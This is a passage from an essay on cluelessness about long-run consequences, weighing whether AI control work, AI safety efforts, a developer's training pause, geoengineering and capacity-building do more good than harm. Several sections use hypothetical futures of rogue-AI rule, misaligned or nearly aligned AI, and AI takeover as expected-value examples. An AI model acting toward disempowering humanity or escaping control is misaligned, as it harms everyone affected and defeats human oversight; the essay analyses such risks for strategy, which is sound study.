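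Changing the intervention would also work. If its designers could cut the probability that goes to malevolent humans from 1 point to half a point, the worst case would rise from −0.15 to about +0.18. But some people think preventing extreme suffering matters far more than creating happiness. For them, the second gap may be much more than ten times the first, and discoveries about AIs or dictators wouldn't necessarily change that.

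### Stopping AI from disempowering humanity

In a fuller case study, DiGiovanni considers work on AI control. He assumes that such work matters only through its effect on which future gets locked in. These are his ranges:

| Future | Change in its probability (percentage points) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AIs | −2 to +1 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent humans | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent humans | Whatever makes the changes sum to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
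| Anything else | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

He says he pulled the numbers "out of thin air" because he thinks we have no reason to prefer narrower ones. He then picks three pairs of cases from within the ranges. In each pair he changes one assumption, and the total changes sign:

| Assumption he changes | First case | Total | Second case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of rule by benevolent humans | 2.0 | +0.0058 | 0.2 | −0.0122 |
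| Effect on the chance of rogue AI rule | Falls by 0.5 points | +0.0005 | Rises by 0.5 points | −0.0045 |
| Where 0.2 points taken from rogue AI rule go | All to benevolent humans | +0.0010 | A fifth to benevolent humans, the rest to "anything else" | −0.0003 |

The first pair of cases shows a failure of outcome robustness. Control work lowers the chance of rogue AI rule by two percentage points in both cases, but in the second the AIs would have made better use of the future than benevolent humans. DiGiovanni allows for this because humans might turn out to be unusually stubborn about philosophy, or less cooperative than the AIs. Karnofsky also takes the possibility seriously, suggesting that AIs that don't quite share our values might be "kind of like our bright side".

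The first total can be negative even if rule by benevolent humans is better than rule by rogue AIs. Rogue AI rule is worth 0.7 in this pair. If benevolent rule were worth 1.0, the total would still be −0.0042, because only half of the two points go to benevolent humans and nearly all of the rest goes to futures worth nothing. The total is positive only if benevolent rule is worth more than 1.42, about twice as much as rogue AI rule.

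The other two pairs show failures of implementation robustness. In the second, control work raises the chance of the very thing it should prevent. In the third, it lowers that chance exactly as planned, but most of the probability goes to something worse. The calculation for the bad case is:

−0.002 × 0.1 + 0.0004 × 0.6 − 0.0016 × 0.2 ≈ −0.0003

Only this last kind of failure matches the problem with the nets. Proving that human rule is better than AI rule, and that control work makes human rule more likely, would deal with the first two pairs but not the third.

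The case study shows which assumptions matter, but it can't show that the sign is undetermined. The totals change sign because DiGiovanni chose ranges that allow both good and bad effects. A critic could reasonably ask how control work would raise the chance of a takeover by as much as half a percentage point when it could lower it by two at best. DiGiovanni accepts that an intervention passes if we have reason to think its intended benefits outweigh its side effects. We can partly judge how large the side effects of AI safety work have been by looking at recent history.

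### Speeding up AI

Some safety work may have brought dangerous AI closer. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, points out that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Safety work can speed up AI by training talented people, attracting money and drawing attention to the technology. Technical results can also speed it up. Critics have blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, for doing this. Safety researchers helped develop the method, and it made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell. People now raise the same worry about research that tests what models can do or studies how they work inside.

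We can only guess how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of the three companies. If other firms would have built the same systems a year later, the safety movement has given the world a year less to prepare. It has also put people who worry about the dangers in charge of some of the leading companies, and nobody can observe what would have happened if they had stayed out. Schmied puts the chance that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far at perhaps 60%, but has little confidence in this figure.

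Wei Dai, whose argument *Quotes* reproduces, says that safety work could also do harm by bringing an AI's release forward. Company leaders and politicians can easily understand some safety problems, and are unlikely to allow a release while one of these looks unsolved. Other problems are obscure, and leaders may release the AI without noticing them. Solving an obvious problem therefore leaves less time before release to work on the obscure ones.

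Suppose a team solves an AI's last obvious problem a year early. If the company would otherwise have delayed release until that problem was solved, the team's success removes a year of work that would have raised the chance of solving an obscure but deadly problem from 40% to 50%. But if competition would have led the company to release the AI with the obvious problem unsolved, the team has made the AI safer and lost no time. Whether the team's overall effect is good or bad therefore depends on how willing companies are to wait.

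### Who ends up in control

Lowering the risk of an AI takeover can mean giving a few people more power. In another interview in *Quotes*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, says that two leading companies can coordinate more easily than ten and are easier for governments to regulate. She adds that even if this prevents the worst outcomes, it leaves very few people in control of an extremely powerful technology, which has usually gone badly in the past.

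Rob Wiblin, who interviewed both Toner and Karnofsky about this, points out that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Suppose that limiting advanced AI to two companies would cut that chance by a tenth of its value and raise the chance of permanent rule by a small group by one percentage point. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 50% expects the policy to reduce that risk by five points and increase the other by one. Someone who puts it at 0.1% expects a reduction of only a hundredth of a point, for the same one-point increase. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the policy helps only if the chance of losing control is above 10%. A donor who can't tell whether the true figure is above 10% therefore can't tell whether the side effect outweighs the benefit.

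The same trade-off arises between countries. DiGiovanni notes that helping the United States win the AI race might give liberal democratic values more influence over the future, but might also raise the risk that the winning AI is misaligned. A lead could instead reduce that risk if the leader used it to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks US models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so a lead of this length isn't enough without an international agreement. The effect of a national lead on misalignment risk therefore depends on its length and how the leader uses it, and the evidence on both is mostly expert judgement.

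An attempt to align an AI could also succeed only partly. An AI that doesn't care about minds might fill space with machinery that feels nothing, while a nearly aligned AI might care about minds but misunderstand what is good for them, and create enormous numbers of them in terrible conditions. Cruel people could also gain control of an AI that obeys its owners perfectly. Schmied adds that future AIs may be able to suffer, in which case methods of controlling them could do harm on a vast scale.

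This is the most speculative of the proposed side effects. Nobody has observed such a near miss, and there is no obvious reason why an almost-aligned AI would create a terrible world more often than a tolerable one. The worry is still hard to dismiss because, in the three-future example, moving one percentage point of probability to the worst future can cancel the benefit of moving ten points to the best one, if the worst future is bad enough. Someone who thinks extreme suffering matters most has much more reason to worry about this than someone who mainly wants humanity to survive.

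People who doubt that survival is good still face this problem if they work against another lock-in event, such as permanent dictatorship, instead of extinction. A successful campaign against dictatorship will also change the chance of war and the speed of AI development, which both affect whether humanity survives. People who doubt that survival is good therefore have reason to doubt that the campaign is good.

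### A developer that slows down

A recent decision by Anthropic shows how a developer's caution can affect its rivals. In September 2026, its CEO, Amodei, called for companies to improve AI more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that six weeks is "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

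The delay probably gives the world much less than six extra weeks, because other companies can carry on training. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of such waits using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The delays are short because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

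The training delay's effect on other developers could easily matter more than its direct effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the delay directly postpones dangerous AI by a week and has a 5% chance of prompting the whole industry to slow down by six months. The possible slowdown adds about nine days in expectation. Part of the effect on other developers is intended, since Amodei wants to show rivals that responsible practices are possible.

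There are some reasons to expect rivals to follow. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. Lotz reports that OpenAI echoed his call for guardrails. A slowdown across the United States might even slow China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. Lifland also thinks that pausing would show China that the United States is serious about an agreement.

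But a six-week delay could let a less careful company take the lead if the leading companies are only a few months apart. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes Anthropic's strategy more broadly. He argues that by competing at the frontier, Anthropic gives its rivals a reason to copy its safety practices, but also a reason to race towards superintelligence. He doubts this is a good trade, because he thinks even Anthropic's safety practices are far from adequate and that a company could set an example from second place.

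The early evidence suggests imitation, but it consists mostly of statements. Rivals' actual training schedules over the next year will be much better evidence. The delay is also weak evidence for Dai's argument, since a developer did hold back a model until it could meet a higher standard. A researcher who helped Anthropic meet the standard sooner might have shortened the wait. But the wait is so short that losing some of it would probably matter little compared with the value of better security.

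A safety project can also do harm by displacing another one. Karnofsky gives the example of an alignment method that excites people, fails, and draws them away from a method that would have worked. DiGiovanni shows how this can spread doubt from one project to another. Suppose that your project is worth +10 on every distribution if we ignore its effect on Bob, but that it stops Bob from carrying out a project worth anything from −50 to +100. The total effect of your project is then:

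10 − 100 = −90 on the distribution most favourable to Bob's project

10 + 50 = +60 on the least favourable

Your project would prevent Bob's as a side effect, and it isn't clear whether Bob's project would be better than nothing. So although your project looked clearly good before you considered this side effect, it's now unclear whether its net effect is good or bad.

### Solar geoengineering

The problem also arises outside AI. Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with particles high in the atmosphere. Suppose a donor who cares mostly about the very long run is considering a campaign to promote it on a large scale.

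We understand the direct effect fairly well, because large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth in a similar way. But a few centuries of milder climate are a small part of what this donor cares about, and the campaign's effect on the risk of extinction or a permanent dictatorship could easily matter more. Cooler weather might prevent wars over water and farmland, but countries might also fight over how much to cool the planet. They might also come to depend on the cooling system, and the planet would warm very quickly if a war or other disaster interrupted it.

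As with nets, the donor can't assume that unforeseen effects cancel out. Past attempts to solve problems with technology may have caused more unforeseen harm than unforeseen good, which counts against the campaign. But people may notice the risks of acting more readily than the risks of doing nothing, so the donor's list of worries may be biased against the campaign.

Geoengineering is more like nets than like work on AI takeover. If its target effect is a better climate for the next few centuries, worth perhaps 1,000 units, a reduction of 1 in 1,000 in the chance of a good lock-in is enough to cancel it. The same reduction would matter much less if the campaign's target effect were a large decrease in the risk of extinction. But the donor would then need evidence that geoengineering lowers that risk, which is much harder to get than evidence that it lowers temperatures.

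### Finding and reducing side effects

Supporters of lock-in work can reply that most of these side effects have a known mechanism and that people can often reduce them. Researchers can keep a result private if it would mainly help companies build more powerful models. They can work on the obscure problems that Dai thinks companies would ignore. People who make AIs easier to control can also design safeguards against anyone who would use obedient AIs to seize power. Partly reducing a side effect can be enough, since halving the harmful shift made the three-future intervention better than doing nothing.

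This reply works well for side effects that people have already thought of, but DiGiovanni worries mainly about the ones they haven't. In the comments on Schmied's list, the two discuss what would follow if our world were a simulation. Schmied thinks a good outcome here would probably be good or neutral for whoever is running the simulation, because it is easy to think of motives that would make this true and hard to think of motives that wouldn't. DiGiovanni answers that the simulators would be alien intelligences whose motives we have no reason to think we understand, and that the motives we can think of are a tiny and biased sample.

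DiGiovanni's position may be weaker in cases less exotic than the simulation example. We know almost nothing about the motives of simulators, but we know a good deal about how companies compete, how research spreads and why governments fight. Experts on these subjects can still miss something decisive, but a careful search that finds no serious side effect is some evidence that there isn't one. Whether that evidence is strong enough depends on how large any missed side effects could be compared with the target effect.

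Supporters can also argue that the intended effect is usually likelier than the side effects. People choose a project because they have reasons to think it will move one thing in one direction, and they adjust it when it doesn't. They have no such reasons to expect it to raise the risk of war. Even a slight advantage is worth a lot at these stakes. Suppose a project will change the chance of a good lock-in by 1 in 10,000, worth 100 units, and is 51% likely to change it for the better:

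0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 100 = +2

Karnofsky, who works on AI safety and thinks it is a great cause, considers even a 51% chance that a project helps too optimistic. He expects the estimate to get closer to 50% as we discover more considerations. A donor who accepts this still has a reason to act if the chance stays above 50%. But if the evidence only narrows it to between 45% and 55%, the expected value lies between −10 and +10. Good intentions make a project more likely to help, but the donor has to show that other evidence doesn't cancel this advantage. This is easiest for projects that affect little besides their target, such as the search for dangerous asteroids.

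The example of the three futures also shows a limit of this reply. In that example, the intended shift is ten times as large as the harmful one, yet the total effect can be negative because the harmful shift is toward a much worse future. Showing that an intervention usually works isn't enough if its rare failures do far more harm than its successes do good.

### Combining interventions

If one project has a side effect that another project reduces, a donor could fund both. Suppose that project A makes AIs easier to control, which also makes it easier for a small group to seize power, while project B spreads power more widely, which also makes AIs harder to control. The table shows how each project changes the two risks, in chances per 100,000:

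| | AI takeover | Permanent dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | −3 | +2 |
| Project B | +2 | −3 |
| Both | −1 | −1 |

Suppose a one-in-100,000 chance of takeover is worth −1 unit, and dictatorship could be anywhere from a tenth as bad as takeover to ten times as bad. Project A alone is then worth between −17 and +2.8 units, and project B alone between −1.7 and +28. Together they are worth between +1.1 and +11, because the combination makes both outcomes less likely. The donor therefore doesn't have to decide which outcome is worse.

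If each project's effects grow in proportion to its funding, the hedge reduces both risks as long as A gets between 40% and 60% of the money. Hedging this way has an advantage over looking for a single project with no serious side effects, and it addresses the trade-off between loss of control and concentration of power that Toner and Wiblin describe.

However, the donor has to know roughly how large the side effects are. If each could be anywhere from 2 to 4 in 100,000, the combination might raise both risks by 1 in 100,000 instead of lowering them. Combining the projects also doesn't offset side effects they share. If both attract talented people to AI companies, or both make a war between great powers more likely, the two effects add up. Project B also can't undo a dictatorship that project A has already helped to make permanent.

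For the hedge to work, the donor also has to pay for both projects. If other people will fund B whatever the donor does, B does not affect the comparison between funding A and keeping the money. The donor then faces A's range of −17 to +2.8, even though the world as a whole has a balanced set of projects. A donor who can afford only A could still hedge by offering to fund A on condition that someone else funds B.

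## Whether building capacity for later avoids the problem

A donor who can't tell which lock-in projects do more good than harm can build capacity by saving the money, paying for research or training people, and let someone who knows more choose a project later. The donor then has to expect that better-informed people with similar values will make good use of what they receive, but doesn't have to foresee how the future will go.

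### Leaving the hard questions to later

Brian Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, calls building capacity for later "punting to the future". He leads up to the idea with an imagined argument with his younger self about seat belts. Safer belts prevent injuries, but the people they save eat chickens and fish, which makes the belts look bad. Safer cars also lead to more driving and more parking lots, which prevent wild animals from living short, painful lives there, so the belts look good again. Extra carbon emissions and other effects follow, so the verdict depends on where one stops.

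Tomasik's solution is to support things that seem to help in a wide range of scenarios, such as cooperation, good institutions and philosophical reflection. He compares us to Socrates trying to work out whether the Higgs boson exists. Socrates could not have answered the question himself, but he could encourage people to think, and more than two thousand years later that sort of thinking produced the answer. Paul Christiano similarly argues that the value of better information doesn't depend on a detailed picture of the world, so the case for it can hold even if our picture is badly wrong.

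Buhler (2025), in *A summary of Tomasik’s Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, retells an example of why learning should help. A boy called Andrew sees people being stuck with needles at a blood drive and decides he wouldn't like to take part, an initial judgement of −1. A few years later he learns that blood donations save lives, which is worth +3. The total is now +2, so he gives blood. Anyone who helped Andrew learn this would have done some good without having to know anything about blood.

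Greaves and MacAskill apply the idea to a whole society. Suppose that on today's evidence no project aimed at the far future beats malaria nets, but further research would very probably find one that does. If later governments or donors would act on the results, paying for the research now could be better than buying nets. A society could also put money into a fund that pays out only when a good enough opportunity comes up. Greaves and MacAskill think this makes it very hard to argue that we can't influence the far future, because a critic would have to show both that nothing we can do now would help and that nobody will ever find anything that would.

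That is a good reply to someone who thinks our effects on the far future are negligible, but a weaker one to someone who thinks they are large and of unknown sign. Research and savings have such effects too. Greaves and MacAskill admit, for example, that a later government might misuse the fund. They would write the fund's mission into a constitution, and they expect compound returns to make up for the remaining risk.

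Whether the returns do so depends on how bad the misuse is. Suppose the fund grows by 5% a year for fifty years, which multiplies it by 11.5, and that each year there is a 2% chance that someone with bad aims takes it over. The chance that it stays in good hands throughout is 36.4%. If the money is simply wasted otherwise, each dollar saved does as much good in expectation as 4.2 dollars would do today:

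0.364 × 11.5 ≈ 4.2

If each misused dollar instead does as much harm as a well-used dollar does good, the result is negative:

(0.364 − 0.636) × 11.5 ≈ −3.1

Compound returns make the harm grow as fast as the good.

### The altruist of 1800

To support his view, Tomasik imagines an effective altruist in 1800, who would have known almost nothing of modern economics, biology, physics or computing. The altruist would almost certainly have guessed wrong about which specific issue would matter most centuries later, but might have guessed that peace, reflection, wisdom and institutions that benefit everyone were important. Tomasik thinks promoting these may have been close to the best thing the altruist could do, and that the same may be true for us.

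DiGiovanni accepts that this is some evidence, but thinks it is weak. We can explain why peace and reflection helped people over the next two centuries, because human welfare depended mostly on familiar social and economic forces. The total welfare of all sentient beings over the whole future may depend on very different things, such as how superintelligent AIs colonise space. Even within the two centuries, the record looks worse if we count animals, since stable and prosperous societies went on to build factory farms. Some dictators also reflected at length on philosophy and formed utopian plans.

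The result also depends on whose goals we use to judge it. Many people in 1800 cared most about saving immortal souls, and by that standard the past two centuries of philosophical reflection have been a disaster.

Buhler has two more objections. A strategy that does well in many scenarios we can imagine may not do well in those we can't. And something we haven't thought of could overturn our judgement that peace or reflection is robust, just as it could overturn the judgement about seat belts.

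I think the example does show that general aims tend to age better than specific ones. It is less useful for deciding what to do, because "wisdom" is a goal and not an action. The altruist of 1800 would still have had to choose which newspapers, societies and politicians to support, and some of those choices would have turned out badly.

Tomasik thinks the biggest danger is that our successors will be intelligent but won't care about what we care about, so he would rather promote wisdom than intelligence. The danger is greater for people with unusual values. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering may worry that a wise majority would spread life, and therefore suffering, through space. Tomasik expects wisdom to help even then, since wiser people should be more willing to understand a minority and compromise with it. He may be right, but this is a prediction about politics in the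 far future, and building capacity was supposed to let us avoid making such predictions.

### Movements, advocacy and influence

DiGiovanni divides capacity-building into high-footprint and low-footprint forms. High-footprint forms, which change many other things while they build capacity, include building a movement, spreading values, trying to make civilisation wiser, and gaining influence over AI developers or the governments that regulate them. Low-footprint forms include saving money, making a few contacts among influential people with very similar priorities, and doing research and sharing it selectively.

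The best-supported side effect of high-footprint capacity building is that it draws attention to dangerous technology, as the early warnings about advanced AI probably did. The mechanism is clear, and the effect on lock-in could be large.

Another possible side effect is that empowering people with good values also empowers the country or company they belong to. This is plausible too, but people disagree about whether it would help or harm safety, as they do about an American lead in the AI race.

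DiGiovanni adds that "power" covers several different things, such as access to advanced AI, influence over governments, bargaining leverage, ideas that spread easily, and protection from catastrophe. Gaining one may mean losing another. For example, safety researchers who join an AI company get access to its models, but their work may also help the company move faster.

A growing movement may also stop sharing its founders' aims, so counting its members or money can be misleading. Suppose 900 of a movement's 1,000 members share those aims and the other 100 work against them, for a net total of 800. If the movement grows to 10,000 members who are evenly split, the net total is zero. These numbers are invented, and most people who don't share a movement's aims don't work against them.

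These strategies work by changing what powerful people do, so it is hard to argue that their side effects are small compared with their benefits. Vinding defends capacity-building but is more tentative about the high-footprint forms and mainly recommends the lower-footprint ones.

### Quiet saving and private research

The proposed side effects of low-footprint strategies are much milder. DiGiovanni imagines someone who saves money for future altruistic opportunities instead of spending it on themselves. Other people might follow this example and save money they would otherwise have given to an urgent project that might have done a lot of good. That could matter if a famous philanthropist announced the plan, but it seems a minor worry for someone who tells nobody.

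Delay is a more serious problem if the saver would otherwise have given the money away at once. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that a lock-in event ends the opportunity to do good with it. After ten years, 5% annual growth has multiplied the money by 1.63, but there is only a 35% chance that it is still useful:

1.63 × 0.35 ≈ 0.57

Waiting is then better only if new knowledge or technology makes each dollar about 1.8 times as effective. This is possible, since small teams can now use AI to write software that needed a very large team a few years ago, as one commenter on Vinding's essay points out. But the commenter adds that some opportunities disappear while we wait, and that we can't all wait for a technology if someone has to do the work it depends on now. Vinding replies that even a great opportunity does little good for people who have no idea how to use it.

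Research may also steer a person towards worse projects. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, someone spends their free time looking for interventions that are robust to unawareness instead of thinking about virtue ethics. This changes which ideas come to mind later, and they end up trying something worse than they would have by default. DiGiovanni thinks such worries look like nitpicking only because we give too much weight to intended consequences and assume our future selves will be perfectly coherent extensions of us.

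Vinding answers that fairly high continuity is enough, and that psychology can tell us whether people have it without a forecast about the far future. Studies that follow adults over time find that people's core values are quite stable relative to other people's, and that concern for others tends to increase with age. This is good evidence that a person who saves for ten years will still want to help. It isn't evidence that they will choose well, and it doesn't apply to a foundation whose trustees change every few years.

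*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a post on the EA Forum, expresses disbelief that learning could be no better than acting at random. Knowledge and resources are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals should want both. The post raises the question of why impartial altruism would be an exception, and whether an AI with the goal of filling the universe with paperclips would also be clueless about whether to learn.

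According to the post, this is less obvious when probabilities are imprecise. For someone with a single probability distribution, free information never makes a choice worse in expectation. But someone with a representor, a set of probability distributions, may be willing to pay to avoid information because it can widen their range of probabilities, which philosophers call dilation.

Suppose, for example, that a friend writes either "yes" or "no" on a card, and you have no idea which. You toss a fair coin without looking at it. A bet that wins 11 units on heads and loses 10 on tails has an expected value of +0.5, so you want to take it. Your friend then looks at the coin and tells you it matches the card, meaning it landed on heads and the card says "yes", or it landed on tails and the card says "no". Heads is now as likely as "yes", which could have any probability from 0 to 100%. The bet's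 expected value could therefore be anything from −10 to +11, and you no longer have a preference. If you had known this would happen, you might have paid your friend not to tell you.

Dilation rarely matters in most of life. A more important difference is the lack of feedback. People who learn medicine or engineering can see whether their patients recover and their bridges stand, but nobody gets this kind of feedback about the total consequences of an act, so we have much less reason to assume that more study leads to better choices.

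### Whether the doubt about lock-in carries over

In their August 2026 exchange, DiGiovanni claimed that capacity-building has the same lack of robustness as attempts to steer lock-in directly. Vinding accepted that the side effects are large but argued that much of the value of capacity is that it lets people act on considerations nobody has thought of yet. If so, capacity is worth more the more considerations we are missing, so our unawareness counts in favour of building it. Vinding admitted that he had stated this argument very briefly and that it needed more work.

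DiGiovanni replied that being able to act on new considerations doesn't help if side effects still dominate the strategy's impact. Vinding thought it a big leap to conclude from large, poorly understood side effects that no comparison is justified at all, partly because he believes justification comes in degrees.

Vinding also appeals to past discoveries that reversed a verdict. Most concerned specific projects, such as campaigns against beef, and few concerned quiet saving or research. People made these discoveries by doing research, often only a little. This favours research over specific projects, although people may also have looked less hard for reasons against doing research.

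DiGiovanni's inheritance claim holds only if the side effect on lock-in is large compared with the benefit of better choices later. Suppose a donor's successor will one day consider a project worth either +100 or −50, including all its side effects, and the evidence only narrows the chance of +100 to between 20% and 90%. The donor can pay for research now.

| What the successor does | If the project is good | If it is harmful | Expected value |
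|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out the project without research | +100 | −50 | −20 to +85 |
| Uses research to find a safe alternative | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Uses research that reveals whether the project is good | +100 | 0 | +20 to +90 |

DiGiovanni points out that finding a safe alternative may not justify the research. The alternative is better than doing nothing, but on some distributions it is up to 80 units worse than the original project. So under maximality, a donor who expects the successor to carry out the original project anyway has no preference for doing the research.

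Research that reveals whether the project is good, by contrast, is between 5 and 40 units better than carrying out the project blindly, so it is better on every distribution. But if the successor simply follows its findings, the research must be right about 95% of the time to beat the blind project on every distribution.

Less accurate research is enough if the successor would otherwise do nothing. If the research is right 80% of the time, whether the project is good or harmful, its value is:

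0.2 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.8 × 0.2 × 50 = +8 when the project is least likely to be good

0.9 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 50 = +71 when it is most likely to be good

A side effect would now have to do at least 8 units of harm to make it doubtful that the overall effect is positive. If the difference between a good and a bad lock-in is again a million units, the research itself would have to lower the chance of a good one by 8 in a million to do that much harm.

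Side effects matter in proportion to the benefit, so making the strategy smaller doesn't help. Someone who saves only $100 will have little effect on a lock-in event, whether accidental or intended. Secrecy does help, because private research influences the world mostly through what its author later does. A private saver's money has some effects before it is used, for example because a bank lends it out, but spending it on a holiday would have had effects too. I see no good reason to think that the difference between these effects is as large as the benefit of a much better choice later.

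The claim that capacity-building inherits the doubts about lock-in is therefore convincing for movements and political influence, but not for the quiet period of saving or private research. The doubt returns when the successor acts. In the last calculation, the research has to be right at least two-thirds of the time. If it might be right only 60% of the time, its value could be as low as −4:

0.2 × 0.6 × 100 − 0.8 × 0.4 × 50 = −4

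A donor who wants to rely on quiet capacity-building has to argue that later people will judge lock-in projects at least this well, or will hold back when they can't. We can reasonably expect them to know more than we do. But Vinding's point about unknown considerations doesn't guarantee that they will know enough, because the more there is to discover, the more they may still be missing when they have to choose.

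### Repairing mistakes later

Michael St Jules has suggested hedging against projects that might backfire by also giving our successors the means to fix the damage. This could justify some high-footprint strategies, because a movement that causes problems today may also train the people who solve them.

How much this helps depends on how long the successors have. Suppose a strategy has a side effect worth −30 if nobody corrects it before a lock-in event, and each year there is a 5% chance that someone notices the harm and undoes it. If the lock-in is fifty years away, the harm has only an 8% chance of lasting until then, so the expected loss is about 2 units. If it is ten years away, the chance is 60% and the expected loss is 18.

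Repair is therefore least effective against the most important side effects, those that affect imminent lock-in events. Some harms are also irreversible from the start. Nobody can make rival companies forget that a technology is possible, whereas a person who saved too much can spend the money next year and a research group can drop a bad idea. Repair also requires the successors to see the harm as a mistake. If the strategy has given power to people with different values, they may not want to undo its effects even if they can.

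## Whether dominant side effects rule out a justified choice

Vinding and DiGiovanni agree that almost any strategy for improving the distant future has large side effects, and that we can estimate these only coarsely. They disagree about what follows. In their August 2026 exchange, Vinding wrote that DiGiovanni seemed to need an inference like this one:

Premise: Side effects that we can estimate only very coarsely dominate an option's total effect.

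Conclusion: We can't justify any comparison of that option with another.

Side effects that outweigh the intended effect don't by themselves rule out a justified choice. If two options had identical side effects, we should prefer the one with the better intended effect, however large and uncertain the side effects were. DiGiovanni accepts that there could be exceptions, but he thinks his essays give general reasons to expect that dominant side effects do rule out a justified choice in real cases.

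In most real choices, the side effects differ and leave each option with a range of expected values, so we need a decision rule to make a choice. The net donation, for example, has an expected value between −20 and +50, because the chance that its main side effect is good could be anything from 20% to 90%. Three approaches give different answers on this same evidence. Under maximality, the donor has no preference between giving and keeping the money. If the donor instead uses a best guess of 55%, giving has an expected value of +15, so the donor should give. A rule that Vinding proposes also favours giving, but only to degree 0.43.

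Many people attacked DiGiovanni's argument in the Cluelessness Critiques Competition, which drew 76 entries. EA Forum users discussed a selection of them from 17 to 23 August 2026. The philosopher Elliott Thornley won the first prize of $2,500 for *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026). Vinding and the pseudonymous defender of bottom-up bracketing won $1,500 each. The judges, DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Clifton, could also have awarded up to $50,000 for an outstanding entry, but they left that prize open because no essay had significantly changed their minds. Their verdict is weak evidence for the argument, since all three had worked on it or on how to act if it is right.

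### How coarse is too coarse

DiGiovanni's conclusion depends on how coarse our understanding is, and Buhler's short story *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) explores where the line falls. A train stops at a series of choices, each a little harder than the last. The first is whether to press a button that would instantly wipe out humanity, which is easy for passengers who think extinction would be bad. They then consider whether to stop a superintelligent AI that is trying to kill everyone, then a group of expert bioengineers, then the leaders of the nuclear powers. Much later, they reach realistic choices, such as whether to try to persuade the US government to take the risk of nuclear extinction more seriously.

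The choices get harder partly because people who survive an attack may become more careful. Suppose that humanity otherwise has a 20% chance of going extinct later, and that surviving an attack would lower this to somewhere between 10% and 20%. If the AI has a 90% chance of killing everyone, its attack raises the total risk of extinction to at least 91%:

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91

If a single national leader launches an attack that has only a 1% chance of killing everyone, the total risk is between 10.9% and 20.8%. Someone who cared only about extinction, and not about the people the attack would kill, could no longer tell whether stopping the attack would help.

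A commenter objected that the button is an easy case only because we know by stipulation what it does. If it were only labelled catastrophic, we would have to wonder what pressing it would do. Buhler answered with the case of the AI, where nobody knows the outcome but stopping the attack still seems clearly better.

One character in Buhler's story stops thinking the choices can be justified well before the first realistic one, although she can't say exactly where the line is. The story doesn't identify a realistic choice that we can justify. But if some uncertain choices are easy, DiGiovanni needs to explain why no real one can be justified, and not just point out that side effects are large and uncertain.

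### Settling on a best guess

The oldest rule is to estimate every effect as well as one can and choose the option with the highest expected value. Gregory Lewis defends a version of this rule in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*. He agrees with Greaves and Mogensen that a glib guess about the far future would miss something important, but he thinks they have misdescribed the problem. In his view, we can give precise credences (degrees of belief) as long as we also recognise how easily they would change.

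Suppose two people each think a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. One has seen it land heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. The other has never seen it tossed and thinks every possible bias equally likely. If the coin now lands heads, the first person's credence in heads on the next toss rises to only about 50.05%, which makes it resilient, while the second person's more fragile credence rises to 67%.

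Lewis uses this difference to explain the two kinds of cluelessness. We are resiliently uncertain whether helping an old lady across the road will lead to a dictator's birth, because no amount of thought would improve our guess. Our credence that economic growth in poor countries is good for the long-term future is fragile. Lewis expects that an hour, a week or a decade of thinking about it would change his estimate, though it would reduce his uncertainty only a little.

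A fragile credence can make it worth thinking before acting. Suppose a donor's best guess for the nets is +15, but a month of study would change it to either +50 or −20 with equal probability. Giving now has an expected value of +15, while studying first and giving only if the answer is +50 has an expected value of 0.5 × 50 = +25, so the study is worth 10 units. If the estimate were resilient, the study would be worth nothing. Lewis thinks effective altruists have probably put too much effort into measuring near-term effects and too little into questions like these.

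Lewis would still prefer AMF to Make-A-Wish if he had to choose immediately. He thinks that communities where fewer children die tend to do better, and that effects such as faster growth probably improve the long run. He admits that this reasoning is guesswork and has little to do with the trials of nets. But he thinks a consequentialist needs only a balance of probabilities, and so should act on even a weak guess if there is nothing else to go on.

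His evidence comes from forecasting. In December 2017, he gave a 10% chance that an EU country other than the UK would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019. He knew very little about politics in the 27 countries. None scheduled one, and his forecast earned a Brier score, which adds up the squared errors, of 0.02:

0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02

A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers every yes-or-no question with 50% scores 0.5. Lewis averaged about 0.23 over all his forecasts, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions. A person whose representor included a probability above 50% for the referendum would have had no preference between taking and declining an even-money bet against it, and so could have passed up a bet that was easy to win.

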